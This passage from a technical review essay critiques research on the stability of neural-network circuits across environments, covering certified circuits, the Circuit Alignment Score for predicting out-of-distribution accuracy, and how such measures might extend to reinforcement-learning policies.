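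The number of groups depends on the cut-off. At 0.4, all 64 subtasks form one group, and as the cut-off approaches 1, each subtask forms its own group. But a method that needs no cut-off showed the same groups, so they are probably real.

It is less clear what the correlations measure. The model has more than 79,000 edges, and most of them probably matter very little to addition. If two subtasks had the same 200 most important edges in the same order, but the rest were ordered randomly, the correlation would be below 0.01. Values around 0.6 must therefore reflect agreement across a large part of the ranking, including many edges that an ordinary circuit would leave out. Some of that agreement may come from parts the model needs for any text. However, Sun found that two subtasks in the same group, adding two seven-digit numbers and adding two eight-digit numbers, shared many of their top 200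 components.

The link with accuracy is also a correlation within one model. Problems with a longer second number could be harder for some other reason, and edge scores may be noisier when the model often fails. To find out whether the model uses different circuits, one could run the circuit for "longer number first" on problems with the longer number second. If it reproduced the full model's answers, including the wrong ones, the two circuits would have more in common than their correlation suggests.

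Sun's second experiment shows that more stability isn't always better. The language model phi-1.5 had to evaluate expressions such as "not (True)". The brackets don't affect the answer here, but the model used different circuits with and without them, and adding them lowered its accuracy by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", brackets can change the answer, so a good model should treat the two versions differently. Similarly, a fetching agent should change its behaviour when a door is locked, so a change in its circuit would not be a concern.

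In a third experiment, stability was higher when models wrote out their reasoning before answering questions about sports. But Sun split the questions into five groups at random, so the groups contained the same kinds of question. The higher stability may only mean that the edge scores were less noisy.

### Circuits that survive changes to the data

A circuit can seem to change with the environment because the search gives a slightly different answer for every set of inputs. Anani and colleagues reduce this problem by repeating the search on random parts of the data. For one class of images, such as crocodiles, the procedure is:

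1. Take 50 images and delete each one with a probability of 60%, which leaves about 20.
2. Search for the circuit using the images that remain.
3. Do this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears.
4. Keep a component if the counts show, with high confidence, that it appears in more than 95% of such searches. Reject it if they show that it is absent from more than 95%. Otherwise make no decision and leave it out.

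For every component that is kept or rejected, the method guarantees with 99.9% confidence that the decision would stay the same after up to $r$ changes to the set of images. A change is an added, deleted or replaced image, and

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold and $p$ is the probability of deletion. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, this is 0.598/0.511 rounded down, or 1. The guarantee therefore covers a change to one image in 50. Moving to a new environment replaces all of them, so the guarantee says nothing about it.

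A higher probability of deletion gives a larger $r$. On a year-comparison task in GPT-2 small, the researchers reached an $r$ of 59 by deleting each of 100 prompts with 99% probability. But this leaves an average of one prompt per sample, and about 37% of samples would contain none. If an empty sample counted as a search that found nothing, no component could appear in 95% of searches, so these figures depend on how the method handles empty samples.

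In the vision experiments, repeating the whole procedure produced very similar circuits. The researchers ran it 40 times for each of 100 classes, and the overlap between two circuits for the same class averaged 0.973. All these runs used one trained network and the same images, so they do not show whether a circuit would stay the same in a new environment or in a network trained from a different seed.

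Anani and colleagues tested whether circuits change with the inputs by repeating their search on other sets of images. Some showed objects in unusual poses or weather, some were blurred, and some were photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers. The circuits found on the new images generally overlapped more with the original ones than they did when an ordinary search was used. Results varied widely on one set, which showed only objects from classes the network doesn't know. That set contains no crocodiles, for example, so it isn't a fair test of whether a circuit for crocodiles survives.

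The researchers also ran the original circuits on the new images. Of the photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the full ResNet-101 network classified 7% correctly, an ordinary circuit 60% and a certified circuit 94%. But they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so the high scores may not show that the circuits generalise. A circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100% on crocodiles. Running the crocodile circuit on pictures of lizards and logs would show how much of its accuracy comes from recognising crocodiles.

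Even if all of it is, the circuit does not explain what the network does with these images, since the network usually gets them wrong. The circuit may compute the right answer while other components override it, or removing those components may simply have made "crocodile" more likely. Agreement between the circuit's answers and the network's matters most for telling these two explanations apart, but it is low in either case.

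### Predicting success from circuits

If good generalisation depends on stable circuits, it might be possible to predict how well a network will do in a new environment by looking at its circuits. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, try this for image classifiers. (OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data.) They find a circuit for each class in each of two domains, such as photographs and sketches, and let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity between the circuit for class $i$ in the first domain and class $j$ in the second. With $c$ classes, the Circuit Alignment Score is

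$$\text{CAS} = \frac{S_{11} + \dots + S_{cc}}{c} - \frac{\text{sum of all the other } S_{ij}}{c^2 - c}$$

The first term is high if each class keeps its circuit from one domain to the other. The second is high if different classes have similar circuits. Take two classes with these similarities:

| | Dog, sketches | Guitar, sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, photographs | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Guitar, photographs | 0.1 | 0.6 |

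The score is (0.8 + 0.6)/2 − (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. It would fall to 0.2 if both same-class similarities dropped to 0.4, or if both similarities between dogs and guitars rose to 0.5. The full table is more informative than the score because it shows which of these changes occurred.

The circuits cover only part of each network. Banerjee and colleagues insert small trainable modules into the later layers of an otherwise frozen network, and build the circuits from neurons in these modules, plus attention heads in one architecture. They treat the circuits as graphs and compare them by their shared patterns of connections. Each node seems to be labelled with its importance but not with which neuron it is. If so, a network could still get a high similarity score if it used entirely different neurons for sketches, as long as they were connected in a similar pattern.

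The main test used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. The 48 networks combined four architectures, four training objectives and three forms of regularisation. Each network trained on three of the four domains, and the researchers compared its circuit-based score with its accuracy on the fourth. The rank correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.58 for centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares activations instead of circuits. The paper describes two different ways of computing CKA, so the size of that gap is uncertain. Accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, a much simpler predictor, had a correlation of 0.73.

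The score also fell as domains became less alike, from 0.62 for paintings and photographs to 0.28 for photographs and sketches. In another experiment, it fell steadily as the researchers shifted generated images from one style towards another. But they trained new networks for each mixture of styles, so the weights changed along with the images.

### What the ranking guarantee assumes

The score needs no data from the target domain, but it does need labelled images from several training domains, because finding a circuit requires running the network on examples. It therefore doesn't depend on the network's weights alone, although Banerjee and colleagues describe it that way. For the test on sketches, the circuits came from photographs, paintings and cartoons. With only one training domain, the score compares that domain with itself, and its rank correlation with accuracy fell to between 0.39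 and 0.52.

They also prove that ranking networks by their scores will eventually recover the ranking by accuracy. The proof has two parts. The first is that averaging over more domains brings the measured score closer to its long-run value. If two networks' long-run scores differ by $m$, and the difference varies between domains with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then the chance of ranking them wrongly after $M$ domains is at most

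$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M\,m^2}$$

This is sound if the domains are independent random samples from those the network will face, but it is weak for small $M$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $m = 0.05$ and three domains, the limit is 1.33, which rules out nothing. Lowering the limit to 5% would take 80 domains.

The second part assumes that whenever one network is more accurate across domains than another, its long-run score is also higher. This is most of what a reader would want the theorem to prove. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that they don't prove it and that it holds only approximately in their experiments.

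They do argue that, in the extreme case, a network with perfect accuracy in every domain must have stable circuits. But they treat any difference between the circuits as harmless rerouting. A network could be right every time and still have a low score if it used one circuit to recognise photographs of dogs by their fur and another to recognise sketches of dogs by their outline.

The experiments therefore support the score, CAS, better than the theorem does, though CAS wasn't always the best predictor in them. On PACS, a method that uses data from outside the training domains reached 0.98 with one architecture, compared with 0.91 for CAS. CAS was slightly ahead on two larger image datasets.

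### Applying such scores to a policy

Goal misgeneralisation directly challenges the assumption. Suppose one CoinRun agent heads for the coin and another heads for the end of the level. While the coin is always at the end, both succeed, and both may use a very stable circuit in every training level. A score based on those levels couldn't distinguish them, but only the first will find a coin that has moved. The same could happen with images if all the training domains shared a misleading cue. At least one training environment has to separate the intended target from the obvious alternatives, so an analyst must already have some idea of what could go wrong.

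Applying the score to a policy also requires a substitute for classes, such as the four colours for the fetching agent. The score would measure the similarity between the circuits for red in small and large rooms, then subtract the similarity between the circuits for red and blue. But circuits for different colours may share nearly everything except the colour input, so this subtraction would give a good agent a low score.

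The most serious difficulty is that the agent's actions determine what it sees. A policy with fixed weights and no memory processes a given observation the same way in every environment, so if its circuit seems to change, it must be receiving different observations. For example, suppose edge A matters only in open spaces and edge B only near walls, and the agent spends 30% of its time in the open in small rooms but 80% in large rooms.

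| | Average importance of A | Average importance of B |
|---|---|---|
| Small rooms | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Large rooms | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A search that kept only the most important edge would find edge B in small rooms and edge A in large ones. The two resulting circuits would have no overlap, even though the agent's behaviour in each kind of room has not changed.

To separate the two effects, an analyst could build matched situations in the simulator, keeping the agent, walls and objects in the same relative positions but making the water murkier or changing the background. She would compare the circuits first on these pairs, and then on the observations the agent encounters when it acts for itself. A large difference only in the second comparison would mean that the agent is visiting different places. If the policy has memory, each pair must also have matching histories. When only the physics changes,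 matched observations are identical, so a policy without memory will always show no difference in the first comparison. The analyst would then have to check whether the same actions still have good results.

Anani and colleagues repeat the circuit search with individual images deleted. For a policy, the analyst should delete whole episodes, because deleting single steps would leave near-copies behind and make the circuit look more stable than it is. She should also include some episodes in which the circuit itself chooses the actions.

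Finally, someone would have to test whether the score predicts a policy's return in environments that weren't used to calculate the score. This would take dozens of policies trained with different seeds and sets of levels, which is feasible for small policies because they need little compute. The score should also predict these returns better than the agent's return on unseen levels from its training environments, which can be measured without searching for circuits.
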